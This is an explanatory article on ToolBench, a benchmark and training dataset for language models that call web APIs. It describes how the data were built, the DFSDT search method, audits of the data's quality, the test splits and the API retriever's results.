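# ToolBench and the evaluation of language models that call many tools

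## What is ToolBench, and what was it built to test?

ToolBench is a dataset and benchmark for language models that use software tools. A model receives a request in ordinary English and has access to real web services. It has to choose which services to call, call them correctly and use the results to answer the request. A group based mainly at Tsinghua University released ToolBench in the summer of 2023. *ToolLLM* (Qin, Liang and colleagues, 2024), published at the machine-learning conference ICLR, describes how the group built it and how the first models performed.

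### How a language model calls a tool

By itself, a language model only produces text, drawing on its training data. It therefore struggles with live information, exact computation and acting on other systems, as Hu, Zhong and colleagues (2026) note in their survey *Agentic Tool Use in Large Language Models*. Tool use gets around these limits by letting the model write requests as text in a fixed format. An ordinary program picks out each request, sends it over the internet and adds the reply to the model's input.

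In ToolBench, an API (application programming interface) is one web function with documented parameters. For example, "Search By Title" finds films and series. Its documentation includes a one-line description, two required parameters (a title and a country), some optional ones (such as films only), a sample call and a sample response. All of this goes into the model's prompt, so the model should be able to call the API even if the API was not in its training data.

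In ToolBench, a *tool* is a named service that offers one or more APIs. The tools come from RapidAPI, an online marketplace where developers publish APIs. ToolBench has 3,451 tools and 16,464 APIs. Other papers often use "tool" to mean a single function, so tool counts from different benchmarks may not be comparable.

This two-call example combines two APIs that Qin and colleagues use as illustrations, and the second response is made up. A user writes that a friend's favorite actress is Hailee Steinfeld, and asks for one of her recent films and where to stream it in the US. The model first writes a brief thought, that it needs a list of recent films, and then a call with the API name `get_extra_character_details` and "Hailee Steinfeld" as the `name` parameter. The program sends the call and gets back her age, 28, and some recent films, among them *Spider-Man: Across the Spider-Verse*. The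 model reads its old prompt plus this response, then writes a second thought and a second call, to Search By Title, with the film's name and "us" as parameters. If the response names one streaming service, the model ends by calling a special function, "Finish with Final Answer", which contains the reply, the only text the user sees.

The model could not have written the second call at the start, because the film's name comes from the first response. This dependency is the main reason such tasks are harder than filling in a single form. Errors also come back as text, so if the first server had been down, the model would have read an error message and had to decide whether to retry, try another API or stop. ToolBench supplies a second special function, "Finish by Giving Up", for the last case.

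The user's request is the *instruction*. The whole sequence of thoughts, calls and responses that leads to the final answer is the *solution path*. In symbols, at step *t* the model produces an action *a*ₜ that depends on the instruction and on everything so far:

*a*ₜ ~ Model( · | instruction, *a*₁, *r*₁, …, *a*ₜ₋₁, *r*ₜ₋₁)

Each *r* is the real response to the call before it, and each action contains a thought, an API name and the parameters. The formula doesn't fix the number or order of steps. Two models can take different routes to an equally good answer, and the same call may return different data next month. For both reasons, Qin and colleagues thought it infeasible to write an answer key, so they have ChatGPT read the solution path and grade it. A language model used this way is called a *model judge*. ToolBench's model judge, ToolEval, follows written rules for deciding what counts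 as a pass.

### ReACT, the basic loop

The cycle of thought, call and response is called ReAct, for "reason and act" (ToolBench writes it "ReACT"), and comes from *ReAct* by Yao, Zhao and colleagues (2022). An agent normally chooses from a set of actions *A*. *ReAct* adds the set *L* of all possible pieces of language, so that the model chooses from *A* ∪ *L*. An element of *L* is a thought. It changes nothing in the outside world and brings back no response, but it lengthens the context on which the next choice depends.

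Yao and colleagues tried this with a deliberately crude Wikipedia API that had three actions: search for a page, look up a string on it, and finish with an answer. They gave PaLM-540B, a large Google model, a few worked examples and compared ReACT with prompting for actions alone or thoughts alone. On FEVER, a fact-checking dataset, ReACT reached 60.9% accuracy, against 58.9% for actions alone and 56.3% for thoughts alone. On HotpotQA, whose questions need two or more Wikipedia passages, ReACT scored 27.4%, against 25.7% for actions alone and 29.4% for thoughts alone. These differences are modest, but the paper also reports that ReACT beat systems trained by imitation or reinforcement learning by 34 percentage points in a text game and 10 in a simulated shop.

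There is some doubt about where the gains come from. *On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models* (2024) attributes them, on tasks such as that same text game, to the close resemblance between the prompt's worked examples and the problem to be solved, and finds that interleaving thoughts with actions contributed little. The finding does not directly apply to ToolBench, because the prompt that Qin and colleagues print for producing solution paths contains instructions but no worked examples. Still, "ReACT" in a table of ToolBench results is best read as the name of a control loop, not a proven aid to reasoning.

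The loop also has the weakness that it only goes forward. Yao and colleagues attributed 47% of a sample of failed HotpotQA runs to faulty reasoning, a category that includes runs where the model gets stuck repeating the same thought and action. Qin and colleagues saw the same problem with web APIs, where a model would keep calling a function incorrectly or call functions that did not exist. Their remedy is DFSDT, a tree search that lets the model drop a failing path and try another.

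### Many calls are not many turns

The film example is a *multi-call* task because the model made two calls in response to a single user message. In a *multi-turn* task, the user speaks more than once, perhaps to supply a missing detail or change the request halfway through. ToolBench tests multi-call tasks, each with a single instruction, after which the model interacts only with APIs until it finishes.

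This is easy to miss in the literature. Qin and colleagues describe a solution path as a "multi-round conversation", but the rounds are between ChatGPT and the APIs. Hu and colleagues likewise use "multi-turn" for interaction between an agent and its environment. *ToolSandbox*, a later benchmark from Apple, makes the distinction clearer. It contrasts itself with tests that use a single user prompt or a dialogue that the model under test did not produce, and it adds a simulated user who replies to the model's own messages.

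The difference affects which abilities a test can measure. If the user in the example had left out the country, a sensible assistant would have asked for it, but a model in ToolBench has no user to ask.

### Why open models needed it

In 2023 the models best known for using tools were closed ones, above all OpenAI's ChatGPT and GPT-4, which outsiders could not inspect. Open models, whose weights anyone can download and retrain, were much worse at it. Qin and colleagues blamed their tuning, which had focused on language tasks and included almost nothing on tools. In their tests, Vicuna and Alpaca, two versions of Meta's open LLaMA model tuned for general dialogue, passed none of the instructions. With plain ReACT prompting, ChatGPT passed 40.2% and GPT-4 passed 57.2%.

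The line between open and closed was not as clean as this suggests. Claude-2, a closed model from Anthropic, passed only 6.8% in the same condition, and OpenAI's older Text-Davinci-003 passed 16.5%. A narrower version of the diagnosis seems safer: what helped was training on tool calls, whoever owned the weights. The group's own model points the same way. ToolLLaMA is a small LLaMA-2 model, with 7 billion parameters, that they fine-tuned on ToolBench's solution paths. It passed 29.0% with ReACT and 66.7% with DFSDT, where ChatGPT with DFSDT passed 64.8%. (The test instructions come out of the same pipeline as the training data, which presumably helped.)

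They also criticized existing datasets. Some contained few APIs, or none that a developer would encounter in practice. APIBench listed 1,645 APIs but called none of them, while API-Bank made real calls but had 53 APIs. Without real responses, a model never has to plan around what an API returned. Building ToolBench involved 469,585 real calls. Every other dataset in the group's comparison had instructions that used one tool each, but real requests often need several, and the output of one tool may determine what input the next one needs.

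Qin and colleagues also objected that earlier work assumed the user would supply exactly the right APIs. The same objection applies to ToolBench's main experiment, in which every model received the APIs from which the instruction had been written, except in one extra run where ToolLLaMA used APIs suggested by a search model. Their comparison with earlier work does not cover whether the user can speak more than once, so ToolBench did not set out to improve on that.

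The original gap has since narrowed a great deal. *ToolGate* (Liu, Peng and colleagues, January 2026) reports results for two open models run on ToolBench's tasks with plain ReACT. Alibaba's Qwen3-235B passed between 46.0% and 53.5% of tasks, depending on the task group, and DeepSeek V3.2 passed between 48.5% and 55.3%. Open models clearly no longer score zero, but the set-up differed from that of 2023, so these figures are not directly comparable with GPT-4's 57.2%. Training methods have also changed. Hu and colleagues place *ToolLLM* in a period, roughly 2023 to 2024, when researchers taught models to use tools by having them imitate recorded examples. They describe a shift since then to reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from the results of its own attempts.

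### A training set, a test set and an evaluator

The name ToolBench covers a training set, a test set, and ToolEval, which does the grading. The training set has 126,486 instructions, each paired with a solution path. Some of the held-out test instructions involve tools or whole categories of tools absent from the training data. All three parts are in one public code repository, which the group opened on 28 May 2023 and replaced with a new version on 27 July, according to the copy of its front page at Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software. The repository's entry in Ecosyste.ms' *awesome-llama* list showed 5,761 stars, GitHub's form of bookmark, in late October 2026, up from 4,906 in March 2025, although the code was last changed in May 2025.

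Because ToolBench bundles several resources, "we used ToolBench" can mean that a paper trained a model on the solution paths, tested one on the instructions, or borrowed the APIs and graded the results in some other way.

ToolBench also uses ChatGPT in several roles. ChatGPT wrote the instructions, produced the solution paths used to train ToolLLaMA, and judged the results. It was also one of the models tested and the reference against which the others' win rates were computed. A habit or blind spot of ChatGPT's could therefore enter at every stage, and comparing one stage with another would not necessarily expose it. This doesn't make the scores wrong, and Qin and colleagues did check the judge against human graders.

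### The other ToolBench

A second, unrelated benchmark is also called ToolBench. Qiantong Xu, Fenglu Hong and colleagues introduced it in *On the Tool Manipulation Capability of Open-Sourced Large Language Models* in May 2023, the same month the Tsinghua group opened its repository. They too wanted open models to catch up with closed ones. Their benchmark is far smaller, with eight task environments, including a weather service, trip booking, Google Sheets and a simulated web shop, and it scores models on predefined test cases. The counts below for both benchmarks come from Qin and colleagues.

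| | ToolBench (Qin and colleagues) | ToolBench (Xu and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| Tools | 3,451 | 8 |
| APIs | 16,464 | 232 |
| Instances | 126,486 | 2,746 |
| Real API calls | 469,585 | 3,926 |
| Average reasoning traces | 4.0 | 5.9 |
| Several tools in one task | yes | no |
| Main score | pass rate and win rate, from a model judge | success rate, for most tasks |

The smaller benchmark is not necessarily easier, and it has the higher average number of reasoning traces. Its results also complicate the finding that open models do poorly with tools. On the leaderboard that Xu's group keeps at Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, each model is given three worked examples before it answers. GPT-4 succeeds on 93.0% of the weather tasks there, Llama-2-70b on 90.0%, and a 13-billion-parameter LLaMA tuned in the Alpaca style on 62.0%. Alpaca scored zero in Qin and colleagues' evaluation.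 The two evaluations used different tasks and probably different models, but open models in 2023 seem to have often managed a call to a small, familiar set of functions after seeing a few examples. They could not read unfamiliar documentation and carry a task through several calls.

Even specialists confuse the two benchmarks. In an appendix, Liu and colleagues describe the 16,464 APIs from RapidAPI, then say that ToolBench also includes a "classic task set" of eight environments, such as OpenWeather, VirtualHome and WebShop. Those environments belong to Xu's benchmark. The mistake does not affect their results, which cover only Qin's three groups of tasks, but it could mislead readers into looking for a part of the dataset that does not exist. The labels are the quickest way to tell which benchmark a paper has used. RapidAPI, a pass rate, or task groups named I1 to I3 or G1 to G3 indicate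 Qin's ToolBench, while a column for Google Sheets or the web shop indicates Xu's.

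## How were its APIs, instructions and example solutions made?

Qin and colleagues built ToolBench in three stages. They collected APIs from RapidAPI, had ChatGPT write instructions that need those APIs, and then had it search for a solution path for each one. People wrote the prompts and 48 seed examples. Almost everything after that came from one version of ChatGPT, gpt-3.5-turbo-16k. This let the group make a very large dataset with little human work, but left many mistakes in it.

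### Collecting the APIs

RapidAPI groups its APIs both into 49 broad *categories*, such as sports, finance and weather, and into more than 500 narrower *collections*, such as database APIs. Tools in one collection can come from different categories.

The group downloaded the documentation of 10,853 tools, which had 53,190 APIs in total. They called each API and threw out those that did not work. They then looked at an example response from each remaining API, and threw out those that were consistently slow or that returned HTML source code or an error message. This left 3,451 tools and 16,464 APIs, a little under a third of each.

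Some responses were still too long for a language model's input. For each API, ChatGPT read one example response and identified fields that could be deleted. The program deletes those fields whenever a response exceeds 1,024 tokens (words or pieces of words). If the result is still too long, it keeps only the first 1,024 tokens, so the model can't use the rest. Qin and colleagues report that, in a human check, the shortened responses kept the important information.

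The filtering tested whether an API responded, but not whether its documentation was right, and a model has only the documentation to tell it how to use an unfamiliar API. Qin and colleagues print one sample tool from the catalogue, EntreAPI Faker, which makes up data for developers testing an application. One of its APIs, misspelled "Longitute", returns a random longitude, but its documentation describes the parameters as limits on the latitude. It is hard to imagine an ordinary user who needs a random longitude, but ChatGPT had to write requests for tools like this one too.

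The filter could also check RapidAPI only as it was at the time. In *Advancing Tool-Augmented Large Language Models via Meta-Verification and Reflection Learning*, Ma, Huang and colleagues (2025) tested 11,302 APIs from RapidAPI and found that only 6,770 worked.

### Writing the instructions

One could make such a dataset by thinking of requests and then looking for APIs that can meet them. Qin and colleagues did the reverse. They sampled a few APIs, gave ChatGPT the documentation, and had it write requests that would need them. ChatGPT also had to list the relevant APIs for each request. In symbols, with the output on the left of the bar and the contents of the prompt on the right:

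ChatGPT( [APIs₁, instruction₁], [APIs₂, instruction₂], … | API₁, …, API_N, seed₁, seed₂, seed₃ )

Starting from the APIs ensures that the instructions cover the whole catalogue and gives each instruction a ready-made list of APIs. The drawback is that ChatGPT has to invent a user need to fit the APIs in the catalogue.

The seeds are example requests written by human experts. There are 12 for the single-tool setting and 36 for the multi-tool setting, and each prompt contains three, drawn at random. ChatGPT had to write ten requests at a time, seven very specific and three long and complicated. Each request had to be at least thirty words long and use two to five APIs. The group also asked for a range of tones and subjects, listing the subjects as "myself, my friends, family, and company". That is probably why so many ToolBench instructions begin with a friend's surprise party or a family trip.

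For single-tool instructions, the group went through the tools one by one. For multi-tool instructions, it drew two to five tools from the same category or the same collection, and at most three APIs from each tool, because most tools on RapidAPI are unrelated and no natural request would cover a random handful of them. The single-tool, same-category and same-collection instructions are labelled I1, I2 and I3 respectively, or G1, G2 and G3 in the data files.

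| Type | APIs in the prompt | Instructions |
|---|---|---|
| I1 | from one tool | 87,413 |
| I2 | from 2 to 5 tools in one category, at most 3 APIs each | 84,815 |
| I3 | from 2 to 5 tools in one collection, at most 3 APIs each | 25,251 |

These counts total 197,479 instructions and exclude those that failed an automatic check. Qin and colleagues discarded an instruction if ChatGPT had listed a relevant API that was not in the sample. The check catches invented API names, but not requests that make no sense or that the listed APIs cannot meet. They also report that a human evaluation found the instructions highly diverse, but a diverse collection can still contain many bad requests.

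### The request has to contain every parameter

Most API calls need parameters, such as a city or a date, and real users often leave some of them out. To avoid such gaps in ToolBench's instructions, Qin and colleagues told ChatGPT to "generate random information for required parameters", such as an exact road instead of "an address" or an invented company name instead of "my company". They also told it to "avoid asking for the input parameters required by the API call" and to put the values directly in the instruction.

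The rule was needed because a ToolBench model has no user who can supply missing details. The training data therefore contain no examples of a model requesting them, and a model gains nothing from being good at detecting gaps in its information.

Even the human-written seeds that ChatGPT worked from do not always follow the rule. In one printed in the paper, a user planning a best friend's birthday party asks for random words as themes, news about party trends, and details of hotels "in my area". The user does not name the area, and none of the four tools in the example could find a hotel, since they supply only quotations, random words, news and chemical elements.

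### Searching for solution paths

In the last stage, ChatGPT received an instruction and all the APIs from the original sample, including those it had not marked as relevant. It could call each API as a function, and it could also call two finishing functions, one for answering and one for giving up. In the printed prompt, these are two settings of one function, `give_answer` and `give_up_and_restart`. Giving up ended only the current path, and ChatGPT then got another try.

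The procedure that allows this is DFSDT, short for "depth-first search-based decision tree". Each node of the tree is an action together with the API's response, and the root is the instruction. The search runs as follows:

1. From the current node, ChatGPT writes a thought and a call. The program makes the call and adds a new node with the response.
2. ChatGPT carries on from the new node, just as in ReACT, until it calls a finishing function.
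3. If it gives a final answer, the search stops. The solution path is the line of nodes from the root to that answer.
4. If it gives up, the program goes back to an earlier node and asks for another action there. The prompt now lists the actions that ChatGPT has already tried from that node and asks for a different one.
5. If the tree reaches a limit on its size before there is an answer, the search fails.

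Chen, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Advancing Tool-Augmented Large Language Models*, give an example with one successful path and four failed ones. Drawn as a tree, with the nodes numbered in the order of the search, it looks like this:

```
0 ── 1 ── 2                          fails
├─── 3 ── 4 ── 5 ── 6                fails
│    └─── 7 ── 8                     fails
└─── 9 ── 10 ── 11                   fails
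     └─── 12 ── 13 ── 14 ── 15       answers
```

After the failure at node 6, the search resumes from node 3 and keeps the work done there. After node 8, it returns to the root. The solution path consists of nodes 0, 9, 12, 13, 14 and 15 and excludes the other ten.

Depth-first search suits the purpose because the group needed only one valid path per instruction. A breadth-first search would extend many paths before finishing any, and every extension requires a paid call to OpenAI.

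A classical depth-first search, as Qin and colleagues describe it, generates several candidate actions at each node, ranks them and follows the best. A language model that ranks *n* candidates by comparing two at a time needs on the order of *n* log *n* comparisons. The group found that the candidate generated first usually ranked first, so they dropped the ranking. DFSDT therefore uses a *pre-order traversal*, which follows each action as soon as ChatGPT has written it and considers an alternative only after a failure. On an easy instruction, where ChatGPT never gives up, DFSDT is identical to ReACT and needs no extra calls to ChatGPT.

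Without the ranking, however, ChatGPT never compares two finished paths. The search ends at the first path that produces an answer, even a wrong one, so the method depends on ChatGPT noticing when it is stuck. Going back restores only the text that ChatGPT had read up to that point, so an email address created by an abandoned call would still exist.

Before processing all the instructions, the group compared DFSDT with ReACT, using ChatGPT for both. DFSDT makes more calls, so they added a third condition, ReACT@N, which reruns ReACT from scratch until it has made as many calls as DFSDT. It counts as a pass if any run succeeds.

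| Pass rate (%) | ReACT | ReACT@N | DFSDT |
|---|---|---|---|
| I1 | 37.8 | 49.4 | 58.0 |
| I2 | 40.6 | 49.4 | 70.6 |
| I3 | 27.6 | 34.6 | 62.8 |
| Average | 35.3 | 44.5 | 63.8 |

(The averages differ a little from ChatGPT's pass rates in the main experiment.)

Extra attempts alone raise the average by 9.2 points, and the way DFSDT uses them adds another 19.3. Its lead over ReACT@N is 8.6 points on I1 but 28.2 on I3, perhaps because restarting a multi-tool task discards more correct early steps. DFSDT may also do better because it shows ChatGPT what it has already tried, while ReACT@N runs ReACT again without that information. The experiment does not separate the benefit of this information from the benefit of the tree.

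### Keeping only the successes

Qin and colleagues ran DFSDT on all the generated instructions and kept only those with a solution path that passed. That left 126,486 instruction-path pairs, or 64% of the total, almost exactly the pass rate in the trial.

Some of the roughly 71,000 lost instructions were not worth keeping, since an API may have been down or the request may have been impossible, but others must have been reasonable tasks that ChatGPT failed. The training set therefore favours tasks that ChatGPT could do in 2023 and gives a model trained on it few examples of anything harder. DFSDT reduces this bias but doesn't remove it. With ReACT alone, the group would have kept only about a third of the instructions, and the losses would have been heaviest in I3.

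The selection also removes mistakes from the paths. In the example tree, the training data shows node 9 following the root but leaves out nodes 1 and 3, which led nowhere. Chen and colleagues restored this information by pairing the action that worked with one that did not wherever a successful path branches. The example tree gives the pairs 9 over 1, 9 over 3 and 12 over 10. They first trained a LLaMA model on the successful paths, and then on these pairs with direct preference optimization, a method that makes the preferred action more likely relative to the rejected one. The second step improved the average pass rate by at least 12%. It also cut the average search from 32.06 steps to 22.62, because the model explored fewer dead ends.

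Ma and colleagues tested more directly whether training on successes harms a model's ability to recover from errors. They used GPT-4 to insert a mistake, such as a wrong parameter or a badly chosen tool, into each of 910 test cases, and measured how often each model corrected it. The general-purpose models LLaMA-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct corrected 29.7% and 35.4% of the errors, respectively. After training on ToolBench, they corrected 7.8% and 9.1%.

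Ma and colleagues conclude that imitating only successful examples impairs error recovery, but their detailed results support this only for mistakes that concern a single API, where the drop is very large. On cases with working APIs, for example, the LLaMA model fell from 28.8% to 4.9% after training on ToolBench. When the mistake was part of a longer multi-tool path, both models improved slightly after the training, from 20.2% to 24.2% and from 21.3% to 25.8%.

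### Errors in the training data

A solution path that passed is not necessarily correct. In *Quality Matters*, Iskander, Cohen and colleagues (2024) checked about 125,000 of the training instances against six criteria, three for the instruction and three for the API calls.

| Criterion | What it requires | Instances that fail |
|---|---|---|
| Specificity | the request contains every necessary detail | 20.4% |
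| Coherence | its parts belong together, in a sensible order | 22.1% |
| Solvability | the available APIs can meet it | 18.2% |
| *Any fault in the instruction* | | 47.3% |
| Parameter alignment | no parameter value is wrong, missing or made up | 47.9% |
| Sufficiency | the calls cover everything in the request | 33.6% |
| Minimality | there are no unnecessary calls | 45.1% |
| *Any fault in the calls* | | 74.4% |
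| *Any fault at all* | | 84.0% |

The 125,000 instances were too many to check by hand, so ChatGPT did the checking here too. It did poorly when asked directly whether a request was specific or coherent, or whether the parameters were right, so Iskander and colleagues turned these questions into simpler tasks. For specificity, ChatGPT tries to extract each required parameter from the request and marks those it cannot find. For coherence, it judges whether each sentence in the request could plausibly follow the one before. For parameter alignment, it compares the values it extracts from the request with the values in the calls. It answers direct questions about the other three criteria.

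To test the reliability of the automatic check, the researchers annotated 50 ToolBench instances themselves. The check agreed with them 86% of the time on whether an instance had any fault. The human labels are not perfect either. On a shared batch of 20 instances, the annotators' agreement beyond chance (kappa, where 1 is perfect) was 0.67 for specificity, 0.51 for coherence and 0.41 for solvability.

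The 47.9% figure for parameter errors may be too high. In the sample of 50, the check caught 92% of the parameter errors that the annotators had found, but only 63% of its alarms were correct. If it behaved the same way on the whole dataset, the true rate would be about 33% (47.9 × 0.63 ÷ 0.92). However, the published scores imply that the annotators themselves found such errors in about 24 of the 50 instances. A reasonable estimate is that between a third and a half of the training instances contain a bad parameter, which is a lot for a dataset meant to teach models to call APIs.

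An example in *Quality Matters* shows where some of these errors come from. A user asks for the weather "for a specific location", along with its address and coordinates, but never names the place. The call in the training data looks up San Francisco. ChatGPT had broken the rule about including every parameter when it wrote the request, and it had no user to ask when it wrote the solution, so it made up a city. A model trained on this solution learns to do the same. Iskander and colleagues found that parameter errors were more common in unspecific requests, but also occurred in many requests that had all the details.

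The overall figure of 84.0% sounds worse than it is because it includes minimality, a criterion that a path fails if it has one superfluous call, even if its answer is perfect. Qin and colleagues noticed that human experts disagree on this point, with some preferring a quick answer from a few APIs and others a path that cross-checks. Strict criteria don't fully explain the figure, though, since by the same method 44.8% of instances had faults in ToolAlpaca, a smaller dataset that also came from ChatGPT. Iskander and colleagues suggest that the gap arises because ToolBench requests can need up to five calls and the documentation of real APIs is often unclear.

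They also checked 674 of the 1,100 test instructions by hand. Of these, 27.6% lacked necessary details, 21.5% were incoherent and 32.7% were unsolvable. The first two rates are fairly close to ChatGPT's estimates for the training set, which makes those estimates more credible. The unsolvable share is much higher than the 18.2% in the training data, perhaps because the pass filter had removed some unsolvable requests from that data. Ma and colleagues report matching error rates for the training set, but they use Iskander and colleagues' protocol, so their paper doesn't independently confirm the rates.

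### Cat facts and NBA news

Many ToolBench requests are odd as well as faulty. Iskander and colleagues quote one from a user planning a surprise birthday party, who wants the email address of a person named Emma Watson at google.com. The user also wants a "formulated product", found by its registration number, to give as a present. In another request, a basketball fan asks for details of all NBA players and a random Chuck Norris joke.

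ChatGPT wrote requests like these under instructions from Qin and colleagues, who illustrated a multi-tool request with an example that combines tools for cat facts, NBA news and hotels. The user in the example wants to name a newborn cat after Kobe, the basketball player, and hold a party for its birth, so they ask for cat facts and NBA news to inspire the name, and for a hotel near home in downtown Houston. Drawing tools from a single category or collection makes such unrelated combinations less likely, but ChatGPT still had to find a story that fit the tools it was given.

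The silliness of these requests may not matter much, since a model that can look up cat facts for a silly request can presumably do so for a sensible one. Their structure is a bigger problem. *Quality Matters* counts incoherent requests, but a coherent request can still be a list of separate tasks. *Efficient and Scalable Estimation of Tool Representations in Vector Space* (2024), which introduces a rival dataset called ToolBank, describes the typical ToolBench request as "Do this, do this, and do this", and attributes this to the random sampling of tools. In such a request, no call needs the result of another. The cat facts and the NBA news can come in either order, unlike the two calls in the Hailee Steinfeld example. An instruction can therefore involve several tools but require little planning. Iskander and colleagues' six criteria don't include dependence between calls, so their audit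 doesn't show how common such instructions are.

The requests also contain details that few people would type. *ToolPlanner* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) compared them with requests from real users, who might write that they are going to Disneyland and want a hotel nearby. Its ToolBench example is about a hiking trip and asks for places near 39.5501° N, 105.7821° W "using the TrueWay Places API". ChatGPT followed its prompt when it supplied coordinates, but not when it named the API, which the prompt told it to avoid where possible.

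Wu and colleagues, who work at Xiaomi, then had three people rate instructions from 1 to 3. ToolBench's original wording scored 2.60 for realism and 2.01 for conciseness. Versions that described only the user's situation scored 2.94 and 2.99. The raters seem to have objected more to the wordiness of ToolBench's requests than to their lack of realism.

Over-detailed requests also make it easier to find suitable APIs. In practice, a model would have to find them among thousands, with the help of a search model called an API retriever. Qin and colleagues trained theirs on the lists of relevant APIs that ChatGPT had written alongside the instructions. *Tool Retrieval Bridge* (2026) points out that retrieval is easier when a request contains information about the API, so the retriever's results may not carry over to vaguer requests from real people.

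### Training on less data, or on new solutions

Iskander and colleagues tested whether a smaller, cleaner set would train a better model. They trained LLaMA-7B on different sets and tested it on 420 instructions that they had approved or repaired. The model passed 35% after training on 10,000 random instances, 52% after training on 10,000 instances that met all six criteria, and 45% after training on the original set of about 73,000. They report that the published ToolLLaMA was also trained on this original set, which is only a subset of the release. The confidence intervals for 52% and 45% overlap slightly, so the safest conclusion is that the clean set did at least as well as the original with about a seventh of the data. The test favored the clean data somewhat, because the researchers had used the same criteria to clean the test instructions.

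They also tried a filter that needs no definition of quality. They showed the model one training instance as a worked example, had it attempt seven handwritten tasks, and scored the instance by how well the model did. A model trained on the 10,000 lowest-scoring instances had a pass rate of only 24%. Adding this filter to the six criteria raised the pass rate from 52% to 54%, well within the margin of error.

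Ma and colleagues went further and replaced the solution paths. They used GPT-4 to review 62,147 ToolBench instructions for missing information, contradictions and general quality, and kept 23,903. They then used it to write new paths with a check at every step, which yielded 11,765 finished instances. On StableToolBench, a later and more repeatable version of the test, a Qwen model trained on these instances had a pass rate of 76.2%, compared with 59.9% for the same model trained on 73,423 original instances. Cleaner data probably explain part of the gain, but a stronger model also wrote the new paths, and a version of GPT-4 graded the results.

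Researchers still use ToolBench as training material in 2026, but often only parts of it. *ToolOmni* (2026) starts from 80,000 instances and has a Qwen model write out the reasoning before each call, because it says the original data lack explicit reasoning steps. This is puzzling, since Qin and colleagues' format includes a thought in every action. A second Qwen model judges the results. The final mix has about 33,000 paths, including 30% with errors so that the trained model learns to recognize them. *ParaTool* (2026) keeps the user requests but none of the solutions. Open models write eight new paths for each request, and StableToolBench's evaluator checks whether they solve it. GPT-4o then compares the successful paths in pairs to choose among them, preferring coherent reasoning and few steps.

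## What do the instruction, tool and category test sets measure?

A model trained on ToolBench might do well on new requests only because it has practiced with the tools they need. Qin and colleagues hoped for more than that. They wanted users to be able to add an API of their own and have the model learn how to call it from its documentation. To test this, they kept some instructions, some tools and some whole categories out of the training data, which gave three conditions:

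- *Inst.*: the instruction is new, but the training data contain other instructions for the same tools.
- *Tool*: the tools are new, but the training data contain other tools from the same RapidAPI category.
- *Cat.*: the tools come from a category that is absent from the training data.

The request "Will it rain in Leeds on Saturday?", made with a fictional weather tool called SkyCast, could belong to any of the three test sets, depending on the training data. If the training data contain other requests that use SkyCast, this is an Inst. task. If they contain other weather tools but not SkyCast, it is a Tool task, and the model has probably learned from those tools that weather APIs need a city or coordinates, and perhaps a date. If they contain no weather tools, it is a Cat. task.

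### Six sets out of a possible nine

Combining these conditions with the three types of instruction would give nine test sets, but ToolBench has six. The numbers are the task counts for each set given in *StableToolBench* (Guo, Cheng and colleagues, 2024), the more repeatable version of the test.

| | Inst. | Tool | Cat. |
|---|---|---|---|
| I1 (one tool) | 200 | 200 | 200 |
| I2 (several tools, one category) | 200 | none | 200 |
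| I3 (several tools, one collection) | 100 | none | none |

Qin and colleagues left out I2-Tool because the I2 training instructions already combine different tools from the same category. They left out I3-Tool and I3-Cat because the I3 training instructions already combine tools from different categories. This explains why the missing sets seemed less interesting, but they could still have been built. For example, one could keep SkyCast out of the training data and then test the model on it alongside a familiar air-quality tool. No multi-tool set is designed to test new tools from a familiar category, and I3 tests only new instructions.

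It is also unclear how strictly the group held tools back. According to Trendshift's *ToolBench* page, which copies the front page of the code repository, they split I1, I2 and I3 into training and test parts separately, then combined the three training parts. Unless they also checked for overlap between types, SkyCast could be missing from the I1 training data and still turn up in I2's. EvalScope's *ToolBench* page, which documents an evaluation toolkit, describes a more direct approach. Its version sorts test cases by whether their tools occurred in training, with 1,588 cases on one side and 781 on the other. (These add up to far more than the number of test instructions, so a case there must be something else.)

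### 1,100 tasks or 1,200?

The six sets in the grid contain 1,100 tasks, but *MetaTool* (2024) gives the total as 1,200, with 200 in each set. That figure probably comes from the repository's front page, which lists 200 instances for "every test set" in Trendshift's copy. An earlier version of the page from OpenBMB, the organization that hosts the code, lists 100 per set, which would make 600.

The published results show that I3-Inst. must have 100 tasks, for a total of 1,100 across the six sets. With 200 tasks, each task is worth half a percentage point, so about half of all pass rates should end in .5. Many do in the other five sets, but all eleven nonzero pass rates that Qin and colleagues report on I3-Inst. are whole numbers. If I3-Inst. had 200 tasks, the odds of that would be about 1 in 2,000.

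The test sets are small enough that a difference of a few points in pass rate may be due to chance. For a pass rate near 60%, the 95% margin of error is about 7 points either way with 200 tasks, and nearly 10 with 100. The published averages give each set equal weight, so an I3 task counts twice as much as a task from any other set.

### Which APIs the model receives

In the main experiment, each model receives the instruction together with the *oracle API set*, which consists of all the APIs ChatGPT was given when it wrote the instruction. Qin and colleagues compare this to a user who specifies which APIs to use. The set can include APIs that ChatGPT did not mark as relevant, so the model still has to choose among them. *What Affects the Stability of Tool Learning?* (2024) found that ToolBench's reference solutions also mix correct tools with irrelevant ones, so three experts picked out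 the correct tools for I1-Inst. and I1-Tool by hand.

Even so, a model given the oracle set does not have to search 16,464 APIs. In the *retrieved* setting, the API retriever instead picks five APIs from the catalogue.

The retriever that Qin and colleagues trained is based on BERT, an older and much smaller language model. It converts the instruction and each API's documentation into *embeddings*, lists of numbers that represent their meaning, and ranks the APIs by how similar their embeddings are to the instruction's. Training moves the embeddings of the APIs on ChatGPT's lists closer to the instruction's and those of a few other APIs further away.

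The group measured the results with NDCG (normalized discounted cumulative gain), which rewards a search engine for placing relevant results near the top. In the formula below, *rel*ᵢ is 1 if the API in position *i* is relevant and 0 if not:

DCG@*k* = *rel*₁/log₂2 + *rel*₂/log₂3 + … + *rel*ₖ/log₂(*k*+1)

NDCG@*k* = DCG@*k* ÷ the highest DCG@*k* possible

Suppose an instruction has two relevant APIs, and the retriever ranks them first and fourth. They contribute 1 and 0.43, for a total of 1.43. Ranking them first and second would have given 1.63, so NDCG@5 is 1.43 ÷ 1.63, or 0.88. Papers usually multiply this by 100. NDCG@1 is the percentage of instructions for which the top-ranked API is relevant.

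| NDCG@1 | I1 | I2 | I3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| BM25, which matches words | 18.4 | 12.0 | 25.2 |
| OpenAI's general embedding model | 57.5 | 36.8 | 54.6 |
| ToolBench's retriever | 84.2 | 68.2 | 81.7 |
| ToolBench's retriever, tested again in 2026 | 75.9 | 63.0 | 28.0 |

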